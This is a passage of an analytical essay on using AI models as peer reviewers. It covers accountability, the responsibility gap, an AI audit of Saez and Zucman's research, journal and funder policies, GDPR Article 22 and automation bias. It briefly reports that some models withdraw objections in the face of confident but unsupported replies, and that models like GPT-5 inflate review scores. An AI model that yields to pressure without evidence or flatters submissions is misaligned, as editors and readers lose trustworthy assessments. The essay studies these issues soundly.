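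However, overworked editors may seldom do what this reply says they could. An editor who forwards three reports with a standard letter gets little benefit from knowing who wrote them. Bloom's point about the median referee applies here too, since AI review should be compared with the accountability that journals actually deliver. Knowing the referees' names still has some value when something serious goes wrong, such as when a referee steals an idea from a paper they rejected.

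### What an AI can answer for

Hong Zhou, who then worked for the publisher Wiley, stated the second premise on The Scholarly Kitchen in 2025, writing that AI can give powerful assistance but has no legal or ethical standing to take ownership of outcomes. The objection is that an AI can give reasons on demand, that anyone with access can rerun and audit it, and that a court or a contract can make its operator pay for mistakes. These features cover some parts of accountability much better than others.

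An AI is good at giving explanations, at least on the surface. It can answer every follow-up question, while an anonymous referee may no longer be available months later. If a reply pointed to the equation in the air pollution study, a model would probably withdraw its objection. But some models also back down when a reply is confident and offers no evidence, so a withdrawal does not show that the objection was wrong. Rerunning the review may not settle the matter either, since the same model can give one paper different scores. A second run can show that the first verdict was partly luck, but someone still has to decide which verdict stands.

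The clearest advantage of an AI referee is that it is easier to audit. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) catalogued errors found in policy research and measured what share of them AI systems detect. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model reached 99% on the part of the test with single errors. Few human referees would take a comparable test, and a journal that tested one would learn little about the others.

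A detection rate of 99% does not measure false alarms, though, because a system that objected to every sentence would also catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms separately, using an earlier model. The false alarm rate would matter most for the air pollution study, which failed because it was wrongly said to contain an error.

An AI's operator can correct a recurring mistake for all later papers by changing the prompt or the model, which is far easier than retraining thousands of referees. That change doesn't correct decisions already made. A journal could let a second AI handle appeals and reverse the first one's decisions, but if the second makes the same mistake, a person must eventually be able to intervene.

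Bearing the consequences of a decision is the hardest part of accountability for an AI to supply. An operator can switch a model off, but this probably doesn't discipline the model the way a threat to reputation disciplines a referee. The operator can lose money or customers, which gives it a reason to make the system more accurate on average, but much less reason to care about any one paper. Even if the operator paid compensation, a doctor would not know whether to keep relying on a published trial until someone re-examined it.

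The operator's liability therefore fills part of the gap, but the three elements of accountability remain divided among the AI, the company and the editor. The AI can explain the verdict but bears no consequences. The company may bear the costs but has never read the paper, and the editor can reopen the decision but may not know whether the objection was correct. The second premise is right that an AI cannot supply all of the accountability, but it is too strong if it means that an AI supplies none.

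### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers and social scientists described this problem long before language models could review papers. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), identified four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers: many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems at fault; people treat bugs as inevitable; they blame the computer itself; and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. All four could affect an AI referee. When authors complain, the journal can point to the supplier, the supplier to the developer of the model, and the developer to terms of use that warn that models make mistakes.

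Nissenbaum thought these barriers could be overcome. One of her remedies was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. She also distinguished liability from accountability, since compensating a victim and answering for what one did are separate obligations.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn create a deeper problem, because they can act in ways for which nobody is to blame. We ordinarily hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do once it has learned from experience. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for its particular actions, and that the machine cannot be responsible either.

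If Matthias is right, neither the developer nor the editor is to blame when an AI overlooks the equation in the air pollution study, because neither could have foreseen it. But a journal can foresee roughly how many such mistakes will occur. If tests show that its AI wrongly rejects 2% of sound papers, and it receives 5,000 sound papers a year, the journal knows that it will wrongly reject about 100 of them. It can fairly be held responsible for accepting that number of errors and for providing no appeal, even though it could not have predicted which papers would be affected. The responsibility gap is therefore a serious obstacle to blaming someone for a single error, but a much smaller obstacle to holding a journal responsible for its choice of system.

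Institutions may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying without it in such conditions, and they received much of the public blame.

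An area chair could end up in the same position. Suppose a conference gives one chair 100 papers, AI reviews of all of them and a single eight-hour day to decide, which leaves just under five minutes per paper. The chair's name is on every decision, so angry authors will complain to the chair, although the organisers chose the system and the schedule. The conference would have someone to bear consequences, but the chair could not explain most of the verdicts and could not have prevented the mistakes.

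Under this argument, the human who answers for the decision must have assessed the paper. Supporters of human responsibility sometimes overlook that merely naming someone is not enough. A rule that assigns blame without giving the person time and authority may be worse than no rule, because it removes the organisers' incentive to fix the system.

### Expertise that editors cannot check

The third premise, that nobody can answer for a judgement they are unable to assess, also implies that editors have long failed to answer for some of their decisions. A medical editor often cannot tell whether a statistician's criticism of a paper's analysis is correct, yet rejects the paper because of it.

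A defender can say that the editor has given part of the work to a person who can answer for the judgement. The statistician has understood the analysis, can defend the criticism, and knows that the editor may ask about it. With an AI review, there is no such person unless a human has checked it.

But people also rely on instruments. A doctor who orders a blood test usually cannot assess the chemistry, and perhaps no one at the laboratory has examined that sample. The laboratory can still vouch for the result because it has tested the machine on samples whose contents it knew. If the result is wrong, the laboratory's staff can investigate, repeat the test and repair the machine. They answer for the result even though they did not assess it individually.

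The third premise therefore needs a qualification, because people can also answer for a judgement if they have good evidence that its source is reliable. An editor could defend relying on an AI to check a regression table if someone had tested the AI on tables with known errors and recorded its false alarms. The editor could not yet defend relying on an AI's verdict that a paper is unimportant, since there are no papers with a known answer to test it on. With this qualification, the argument is much stronger for judgements of novelty and importance than for routine error checks.

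This also raises doubts about human referees. Hardly any journal has tested its statisticians on papers with known errors, so editors trust them based on their qualifications, reputation and past reports. These are reasonable grounds, but weaker evidence than a well-designed test would give.

### One human judge or several

Even if all the premises were true, they would not show that journals need human referees. The conclusion is that one human must have assessed the paper, and that human could be the editor. A journal could commission every report from an AI, and its editor could read the paper, check the main objections and decide.

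NeurIPS 2025 had about 13 submissions for each area chair. A chair who properly assessed each one would in effect be a referee with the power to decide. If each assessment took four hours, as Jacobson assumes for referees, the chair would need 52 hours. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer, but it is half the time two human referees would spend on the same papers.

The arrangement fails when the editor does not know the field well enough, because the journal then needs a specialist too. So the argument supports requiring at least one competent human judge, but not the usual panel of two or three. Requiring more than one needs a separate reason, such as the risk that a single judge is wrong.

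The first premise can also be read more permissively, as requiring someone to answer for the procedure but not for each verdict. Some research funders draw lots among applications of similar quality. Nobody can explain an individual result except by describing the draw, but the funder can defend its decision to use a lottery. A journal could likewise defend its choice of an AI referee and promise that a human will assess any paper whose authors appeal. At a conference that rejects 30,000 papers, if one author team in ten appealed, people would have to assess 3,000 papers.

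An appeals process would provide real accountability, and it may well be enough for a rejection over a missing data file. For more important decisions, it has two weaknesses. First, a doctoral student who wins an appeal after the hiring season has ended may already have lost the job, so a later correction is worth less than a careful first decision. Second, no author appeals a wrong acceptance. Readers could complain, but they would first have to notice the error, and certification is supposed to help the readers who can't.

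Ye tries to identify where a human must be involved without requiring people to do everything themselves. Ye calls a judgement "unowned" when AI has shaped it and no accountable human or institution is prepared to take responsibility for it. This can happen even if a referee has disclosed using AI. A record of the exchange may show where an objection came from, but not whether the referee understood and adopted it.

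Ye therefore proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". At each one, a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. In peer review, the checkpoints could include the assessment of novelty, the identification of weaknesses and the final recommendation. For example, if an AI generates the claim that a 2021 paper already introduced the same method, the referee would have to open that paper, compare it with the submission and be ready to tell the authors what the two have in common. The referee would not have to save every prompt, because the checkpoint concerns the claim and not how the referee arrived at it.

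Ye also wants referees to be able to disclose AI use without automatic punishment. As a parallel, Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but hid it from colleagues who might think them lazy. A referee who fears the same reaction will hide the AI's role, and the editor then won't know which judgements to ask about.

The proposal is sensible, but a referee who pasted in a chatbot's report can also claim to own the recommendation by ticking a box beside it. Checkpoints are useful only if editors or authors sometimes ask questions and the answers have consequences. Ye's definition also leaves open whether an institution could own a judgement that no individual in it has assessed. On the laboratory model, an institution could do so for kinds of judgement that it has tested. Ye's own examples suggest a stricter view, because they all require a person who understands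 the reasoning.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed what can happen when an AI judges published research and nobody visibly takes responsibility for the judgement. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are known for their work on inequality and for supporting wealth taxes. In late October, a website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* reported 2,035 problems in 138 of their papers, most written with co-authors, and classed 147 as serious enough to change a headline number.

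Two AI agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper separately. They recomputed the main figures, where possible from original sources such as tax statistics, and checked whether cited works supported the claims. A third agent tried to refute each reported problem and discarded those it refuted. It also looked for problems that both auditors had missed, and graded the remaining problems as major, moderate or minor.

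The economist Tyler Cowen made the site famous. In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a post of 28 October on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2026) thanked an anonymous reader for the work, which he described as extensive and thorough. He called for "a radical revaluation" of Saez and Zucman's research and the policy arguments based on it. He did not mention checking any of the findings himself.

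Zucman replied on X the next day. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that he called the promotion of the audit a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", and brought up Cowen's connection to the investor Peter Thiel. Zucman also said that researchers worldwide had scrutinised the work for years and that its code and data were public. Kelkar, who teaches at Berkeley with both economists, notes that the auditor had shared neither data nor code as of 16 November. Neither seems to have been released since.

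Some findings can be checked without knowing who made them. One concerns a working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman, which proposes that British households worth over £100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, with income tax counting towards the minimum. The paper assumes that these households already pay 0.2% of their wealth in income tax. According to the audit, a study that the paper cites gives a figure of 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. A household with £500 million would have to pay at least £10 million. It would owe £9 million more if it already pays 0.2%, but only £4 million more if it already pays 1.2%.

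EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reports that this lowers the estimated revenue across all households from £10.41 billion to about £8.01 billion. Anyone can check the audit against the cited study. Zucman's remarks about Cowen's motives have no bearing on whether the audit is right, and neither does his appeal to years of scrutiny, since the paper came out in July and had not been peer reviewed.

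Other findings are harder to settle from outside. The audit reports that its agents could not reproduce one paper's numbers from the public data files. Without the agents' code, Saez and Zucman cannot tell whether the files were incomplete or the agents made a mistake. Another criticism is that the same paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, although government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. This modelling assumption is disputed, and the paper discusses the alternative.

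The totals are the least informative part of the audit. AI reviewers flagged 4,158 issues in 100 randomly chosen papers that leading economics journals had accepted, according to figures from The Economist quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). That is about 42 per paper, compared with 15 in the audit. But only one in ten of those papers had a grave error, while the audit reports that 69% of Saez and Zucman's papers "have at least one". This presumably means at least one of the 147 serious problems, though EconoTimes took it to mean a problem of any kind. The two exercises also used different systems and definitions, and a person had looked over the serious errors in The Economist's sample. Showing that Saez and Zucman are unusually careless would require the same agents to audit other economists by the same rules.

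The site also reports that 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the papers' claims. This may be evidence of bias, but the third agent graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's headline claim. An error that made the claim too weak would hardly undermine it, so such errors may have received lower grades. The slides *Replication reflections* warn of "negative fishing", in which someone reanalyses a study in many ways without a plan fixed in advance and can pick the results that damage it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened here, because the instructions to the agents are not public.

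The audit's defenders have a good case too. An error matters whoever finds it, and the auditor may have had good reason to fear retaliation from prominent economists. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose view Kelkar summarises, welcomes the falling cost of checking published research and expects much more such checking. But he also insists that replications must themselves be replicable, and he considers the auditor's failure to meet that standard enough reason to ignore the audit. That is a fair response to the totals, but it goes too far for the British tax estimate, which readers can verify for themselves.

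The three parts of accountability were scattered among people who could each provide only some of them:

| Who | Could explain | Could correct | Bears consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anonymous auditor | How the agents worked and what they discarded | The website | None while anonymous |
| Cowen | Why he found the audit credible | His own post | Risk to his reputation |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | How their models generally behave | Later models | Few, since they did not publish the findings |
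| Saez, Zucman and their co-authors | Their data and assumptions | Their papers | Damage to their reputations, even from false findings |

The auditor has apparently revised the site at least once, since Kelkar links to an earlier version, so corrections are possible. But Saez and Zucman have no assurance that anyone will consider their objections. They also face most of the work. Spending one hour on each of the 2,035 problems would take an economist about a year of full-time work, and the auditor could produce another 2,000 in that time.

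Anonymity alone did not cause this. Referees are anonymous too, but an editor knows their names and decides what to do with their reports. Cowen could have done something similar by asking for the code, having specialists check a sample and inviting a reply before publishing. Instead, a count of unchecked problems was used to judge two careers. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that AI tools for evaluating science are especially prone to this kind of misuse, in which people take a marker of credibility out of context and use it for a purpose it does not suit. Several entries on the site make more qualified claims than the headline. One says that the effect a paper found is real but its cause is uncertain, and another that correcting a comparison with the United States would probably strengthen the paper's point.

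Signed criticism can be just as severe. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) accused the economists Auten and Splinter of assigning untaxed partnership income to people much less rich than its real owners, which they said biased the measured share of the top 1%. Auten and Splinter knew whom to answer, and each side risked its reputation if it was wrong. Such exchanges are slow, and both sides have a stake in the outcome, but identifiable people are responsible for any error in the criticism.

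AI audits can work the same way. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, put their names to a system that flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 economics articles or their appendices. They made it open-source and disclosed that Schwartz had worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, also released their code and had eleven researchers check 120 of their AI's findings. The researchers judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial.

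If the Saez and Zucman audit were equally accurate, about 35 of its 2,035 findings would be false. At the error rates of 14% to 18% that Kim and colleagues found for AI criticisms of *Nature*-family papers, about 280 to 370 would be false. A named economist could narrow this range by checking a random sample of the findings and publishing the results. The 147 serious findings deserve individual attention. Before a journal corrected or retracted a paper because of one, an editor or referee would need to verify it, hear the authors' reply and sign the decision.

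## Whether a human sign-off is enough

An editor can sign a decision without understanding the paper or seriously considering a different verdict. Current rules on AI in peer review mostly require a human to stay responsible, but give much less detail about what that person has to do.

### What the rules require

Some rules protect confidentiality by limiting which AI systems may receive an unpublished manuscript, while others determine whether an AI may assess the paper at all. A journal could follow the strictest confidentiality rule and still replace every referee with a model running on its own computers.

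The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations most medical journals follow, announced a new section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). The ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* deals mainly with confidentiality and disclosure. Referees must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission, keep the manuscript confidential, disclose any AI use and make sure that the content is valid. The ICMJE does not say that the judgement must start with a human, so a journal could apparently let referees submit AI-written reports if they checked and disclosed them.

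Publishers are more explicit about who judges a manuscript. The main texts are Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* and Frontiers' *AIRA Review Guide*.

| Organisation | May a referee give an AI the manuscript? | Who judges the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Only with assured confidentiality or permission | Left to the journal, but the referee must check any AI content |
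| Elsevier | No | The referee and the editor, with AI only in support |
| Springer Nature | To a limited extent, in secure or institutionally approved tools | The referee, who must not delegate critique or judgement |
| Frontiers | Yes, in the publisher's own assistant | Referees and editors remain responsible |

Elsevier's ban on uploading manuscripts also helps keep the judgement human, because a model can hardly review a paper it hasn't been given. This protection may not last. Panda (2026), in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, quotes Elsevier's head of generative AI policy as saying that the company is building AI support for referees into its own systems. Frontiers already offers a chat assistant that answers referees' questions about a manuscript and helps them find gaps in it. Once a publisher supplies the tool, confidentiality is no longer an obstacle, and only the rule on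 judgement prevents a referee from handing it the whole review.

A rule that referees must be able to defend their verdicts is hard to apply. *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026) classes polishing a text as green and delegating peer review to an LLM as red. In between, an AI may contribute to a critique if the referee verifies and discloses its contribution and the human judgement is "demonstrable". This is close to requiring that the referee be able to defend the verdict, but the policy does not explain how a referee would demonstrate their judgement.

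The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has recommended caution for years. On its page about its 2021 discussion document, COPE notes the need "to use AI only alongside human decision-making". More detailed common standards were still under discussion in June 2026, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026).

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has one of the strictest rules among research funders. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bans referees from using generative AI. The notice, as quoted in AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023), cites confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores an application. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the ban, and no later notice seems to have lifted it.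 But if the NIH ran a secure model on its own computers, confidentiality would no longer justify the ban, and the agency would need another reason to keep it.

Other US agencies seem to be moving in that direction. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also cited confidentiality in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023). Two years later, Inside Higher Ed (2025) quoted a memo that told NSF programme officers to rely on automated review tools as much as they could, above all on those that pick out proposals the agency can send back unreviewed. *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a post on Granted AI's company blog, reports that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will pilot a secure LLM in reviewing proposals for one programme.

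To see how common each approach is, Fichtl and colleagues collected the policies of 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026:

| Policy on referees' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Partly allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |

Of the 18 medical journals that partly allowed AI, 15 prohibited referees from uploading manuscripts. The conferences mostly allowed AI help with language. Some of the journal figures may be out of date, because Elsevier announced a revised policy three months after the survey, and Springer Nature's revised policy is dated then too.

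Most of these rules concern the writing of reports, but AI can influence a verdict before anyone writes a report. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which lists journals that meet its quality standards, rejected a journal because a proprietary AI chose its referees without human oversight. According to Smith (2025, *Peer-review using AI*), DOAJ's reasons included the risk that such a system picks unsuitable referees or invents them. If the system sends a paper to three people who reject the paper's whole approach, that selection may settle the outcome even though humans write every report and sign the decision.

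### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation deals with a similar problem. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would make the contract exception easier to use.

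In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

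A journal could be in the lender's position if it buys AI scores from a company and its editor rejects 98 of every 100 papers that score below 4. The editor signs each rejection, but by the reasoning in SCHUFA the score may already be the decision. If the journal runs the AI itself, the test is whether the editor's involvement is real. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

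It is unclear whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers rejected papers. The article protects people, and a journal could argue that it assessed a manuscript rather than its author. That argument looks weak after the EU Court of Justice's 2017 Nowak ruling, which treated a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them as the candidate's personal data. A referee's comments on a named author's paper seem similar.

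Whether a rejection affects an author "similarly significantly" is harder to judge. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Most authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere, which makes a single rejection less serious than losing a job. But a doctoral student whose contract ends before the next conference may lose a job as a result, and a rejected grant application can put a whole team out of work. No court seems to have decided the question.

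Even if Article 22 of the GDPR applied, it would help only some of the people affected. An author could demand that a human review a rejection, but a patient harmed by a wrongly accepted trial would have no such right against the journal. The journal would also still have to work out how much a human must do before the decision is really that person's own.

### Half an hour per paper

Take an editor who has 20 papers and 10 hours to decide on them. That leaves 30 minutes for each paper, including the time to read the AI reports. Fichtl and colleagues measured the length of 50 papers from ICLR 2026 and of the reviews that people and GPT-5 wrote about them. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take this long:

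| Text | Average words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with appendix | 15,334 | 61 minutes |
| One GPT-5 review | 3,447 | 14 minutes |
| One human review | 454 | 2 minutes |

If the journal gets two such AI reviews, the editor needs almost 28 minutes to read them and has about two minutes left for the paper. Three human reviews would take less than six minutes in total. Replacing the referees has made the editor's task harder, although the reports may be better.

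If there is only one AI review, the editor has 16 minutes to check it. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, and the human reviews a median of 11. If checking a concern against the paper takes two minutes, the editor can check eight of the 36 and must accept the other 28 unchecked.

The problem is worse because disagreeing with the AI takes more effort than agreeing. An editor can accept its recommendation with a click, but overruling it requires finding a reason, writing it down and perhaps defending it to a chief editor. An editor who is running late will probably overrule the AI less often, whether or not its reports are good. The decision still carries the editor's name, which creates the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

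A journal could improve this check considerably by asking for shorter reports. If the AI made five criticisms in 300 words, the editor could read the report in just over a minute and spend nearly six minutes checking each criticism. That would be enough to test the criticisms properly, but the editor would have no time left to look for problems the AI missed.

### Evidence of automation bias

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The best-known evidence from peer review is *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), in which Russo Latona and colleagues used a detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of cases. Among similar papers matched near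 the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 4.9 percentage points higher.

Automation bias could explain this result if referees adopt a model's generous rating and area chairs then fail to correct it. But lenient referees may be more likely to use AI in the first place, and detectors make mistakes. In 2026, ICML assigned its two AI policies partly at random, and acceptance rates under the two differed by only half a percentage point. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because the comparison covered all papers, not just borderline ones, and neither policy let an AI supply the judgement.

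In later tests, models scored papers generously enough to mislead a trusting editor. On the ICLR 2026 papers, human referees gave an average score of 4.3 and GPT-5 gave 6.8. GPT-5 gave even the rejected papers 6.4, higher than the 5.2 that referees gave the accepted ones. Its scores still correlated at 0.62 with the referees' average, so an editor who knew about the inflation could learn something from them. Scores from Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, would be almost useless to that editor because it gave accepted papers 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03.

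No published experiment seems to have measured automation bias directly in journal editors, which would require giving them advice that the researchers know is wrong. The clearest comparison comes from radiology. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

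Refereeing differs from reading a mammogram because a referee can take hours and see the AI's reasons. Those reasons may make a false objection either easier to refute or more persuasive. The NeurIPS experiment with randomly assigned AI help could provide better evidence, especially if its researchers check which of the model's false criticisms appear in the final reviews.

### How area chairs work

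The effect of a sign-off also depends on the habits of the person who gives it. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people who had served as ICLR area chairs. Some guided the discussion and argued for papers they found promising. Others acted more like judges and deferred to the referees' consensus.

An editor can reasonably defer to the referees when three people have read the paper separately. If AI systems replace those people, a hands-off editor who keeps the same habit will defer to the AI. Two editors with identical powers at the same journal could therefore differ in whether they decide on papers themselves or only confirm the AI's recommendations.

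The chairs also discussed mock-ups of four AI tools. One labelled the arguments in each review, another rated how well a review met the conference's standards, a third summarised the reviews, and the last linked each comment to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs were cautiously optimistic, but worried that such tools would amplify bias, misinterpret reviews or encourage over-reliance. The linking tool seems the safest way to keep the chair's decision meaningful, because it makes comments quicker to check against the paper. A summary reduces the amount to read, but could omit things, as could the discussion summaries that AAAI planned.

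The researchers contacted 540 chairs and interviewed 27 of them in August and September 2023, before large conferences had official AI reviews. The interviews show that chairs' practices vary, but not how common each practice is today.

### Conditions for a meaningful decision

A human decision needs at least five things to be more than a signature:

| Condition | What the editor needs | Sign that it is missing |
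|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to read the central parts of the paper and check the objections that matter | The AI reports fill the whole time slot |
| Competence | Knowledge of the field and of the AI's usual mistakes | The editor cannot say why an objection is serious |
| Other information | The paper, the authors' reply or a human opinion formed without the AI | The editor has read only AI reports and summaries |
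| Power to overrule | Freedom to disagree without special permission or a penalty | Agreement takes a click and disagreement takes an hour |
| Record of overruling | A log of disagreements, reasons and later corrections | Nobody knows how often editors disagree with the AI |

The main constraint is time, but AI reviewing would free a lot of it. At four hours per report, two human referees for each of the editor's 20 papers would spend 160 hours, and the editor would spend another 10. If an AI replaced the referees and the editor took two hours per paper, the total human time would fall from 170 hours to 40. But the savings would go to 40 referees, while one editor would have to find another 30 hours. A journal would have to pay that editor or recruit several more. Institutions sometimes also cut back human discussion for reasons unrelated to AI. After a lapse in government funding in 2025,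 the NIH had its panels discuss only 30% to 35% of grant applications. The NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended this practice.

If an editor overrules the AI on 2 of 200 papers, the AI may be excellent or the editor may not be checking. A journal could find out which by occasionally planting a false objection in the AI's review, such as a claim that the paper lacks a table it contains, and correcting it before the decision goes out. An editor who misses most of the planted errors is probably missing real ones too. Editors should know that such tests take place.

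An editor who can overrule the AI can also make the decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right about 16 of 20 papers and the editor overrules it on four. If three of these changes are correct, the journal gets 18 verdicts right, but if only one is, it gets 14 right. Arous and colleagues cite studies from other high-stakes fields in which people working with AI did no better than one of the two alone, or even did worse. For error checking, a journal could use its record to decide when editors should defer. For judgments of importance, there are no right answers to count, so the editor's power has to rest on accountability and on knowing what the field values.

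Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, doubts that rules like these can work. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that required human oversight, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies call for, and that the requirement can make a flawed system look safe. He wants institutions to show that oversight works before they adopt the system. A journal could do this fairly cheaply by testing its editors with planted errors. If they failed even with two hours per paper, the journal should not use their signatures to justify the AI's decisions.

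Many human decisions today would also fail these conditions, since editors often follow referees without reading the paper closely. That is a reason to apply the conditions to those decisions too, but it does not justify signing off on an AI's verdict without meeting them.

### Limiting the authority of every review

Wang and colleagues start from this wider problem. To limit the influence of any review, human or AI, they propose four principles:

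1. The reviewer who writes a critique should not alone turn it into a score or recommendation.
2. Someone else should check an influential judgement before it counts.
3. Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgement and have it changed or withdrawn.
4. If a judgement influenced a decision and later proves to have poor support, the record should show both the judgement and its correction.

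Under the second principle, a checker examines an existing objection instead of reviewing the whole paper as another referee would. The checker asks whether the evidence supports the objection, whether it rests on a correct reading of the paper, and whether it is serious enough to affect the verdict. In the air pollution study, a checker would have looked for the supposedly missing correction, found the equation and stopped the objection before it reached the editor. Ordinary review might also have caught the mistake after the authors replied, but by then the editor could already have formed a poor opinion of the paper.

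Wang and colleagues suggest two parallel tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree or disagree and what it left out before judging the paper themselves. In the other, people write the critiques and an AI assigns the rating that best fits each one. The editor sees the results of both. Although a human still makes the decision, the second track fits badly with Springer Nature's rule that AI must not determine evaluations. That rule protects human judgement from AI, but under the four principles human judgement must be checked too.

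In a trial of the design on one borderline paper, four people supervised the AI's critique and an experienced area chair made the decision. All four supervisors found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two are reported to have consulted the manuscript, which they did voluntarily. If the others judged the critique without opening the paper, the task may have felt easier because they skipped the reading that makes supervision meaningful. The area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder.

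The four principles and the five conditions address different weaknesses. Checking each objection protects authors from false criticism but does little to reveal serious errors that no reviewer mentioned. An editor with time and independent information has some chance of noticing them. The principles also leave the final decision to the editor, who needs the competence and power to make it. For the editor with 30 minutes per paper, the most useful combination would be a short list of objections that someone has already checked against the manuscript, leaving most of the half hour for the paper itself.

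## What happens to authors, reviewers and publishers over time

The editor who has half an hour for each of 20 papers would have only 15 minutes for each if 40 arrived. AI refereeing could change how many papers authors send, how many people can still referee them, and who controls the process. Most of these effects are predictions, because no field has used AI referees for long enough to show them, but the shortage of referees and the new limits on submissions are already visible.

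### Which papers authors send

Submitting a paper is worthwhile for an author if the chance of acceptance multiplied by its value exceeds the burden of submitting, which includes preparing the manuscript and waiting for months while the paper could have appeared elsewhere. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 and the burden is 5. If a weak paper has a 3% chance of acceptance, submitting it is worth only 3 on average, so its author doesn't submit it. If the chance rises to 8%, submitting is worth 8, and the author sends it.

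*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) builds a mathematical model on this rule. *PLOS Biology* published the paper in 2026 as *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. In the model, a leading journal has a fixed number of places, and authors know only roughly how good their papers are. When submissions rise, editors must give their best referees more work or invite less suitable ones, and either way the reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them and submissions rise again.

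A fairly small loss of accuracy can change an author's decision about whether to submit a weak paper. Suppose the paper deserves a score two points below the journal's bar, and referees' errors follow a normal distribution. If their typical error is 1.06 points, the paper has a 3% chance of acceptance. If the error is a third larger, at 1.42 points, the chance is 8%. The journal will raise its bar because it still has the same number of places, but in the model submissions still increase.

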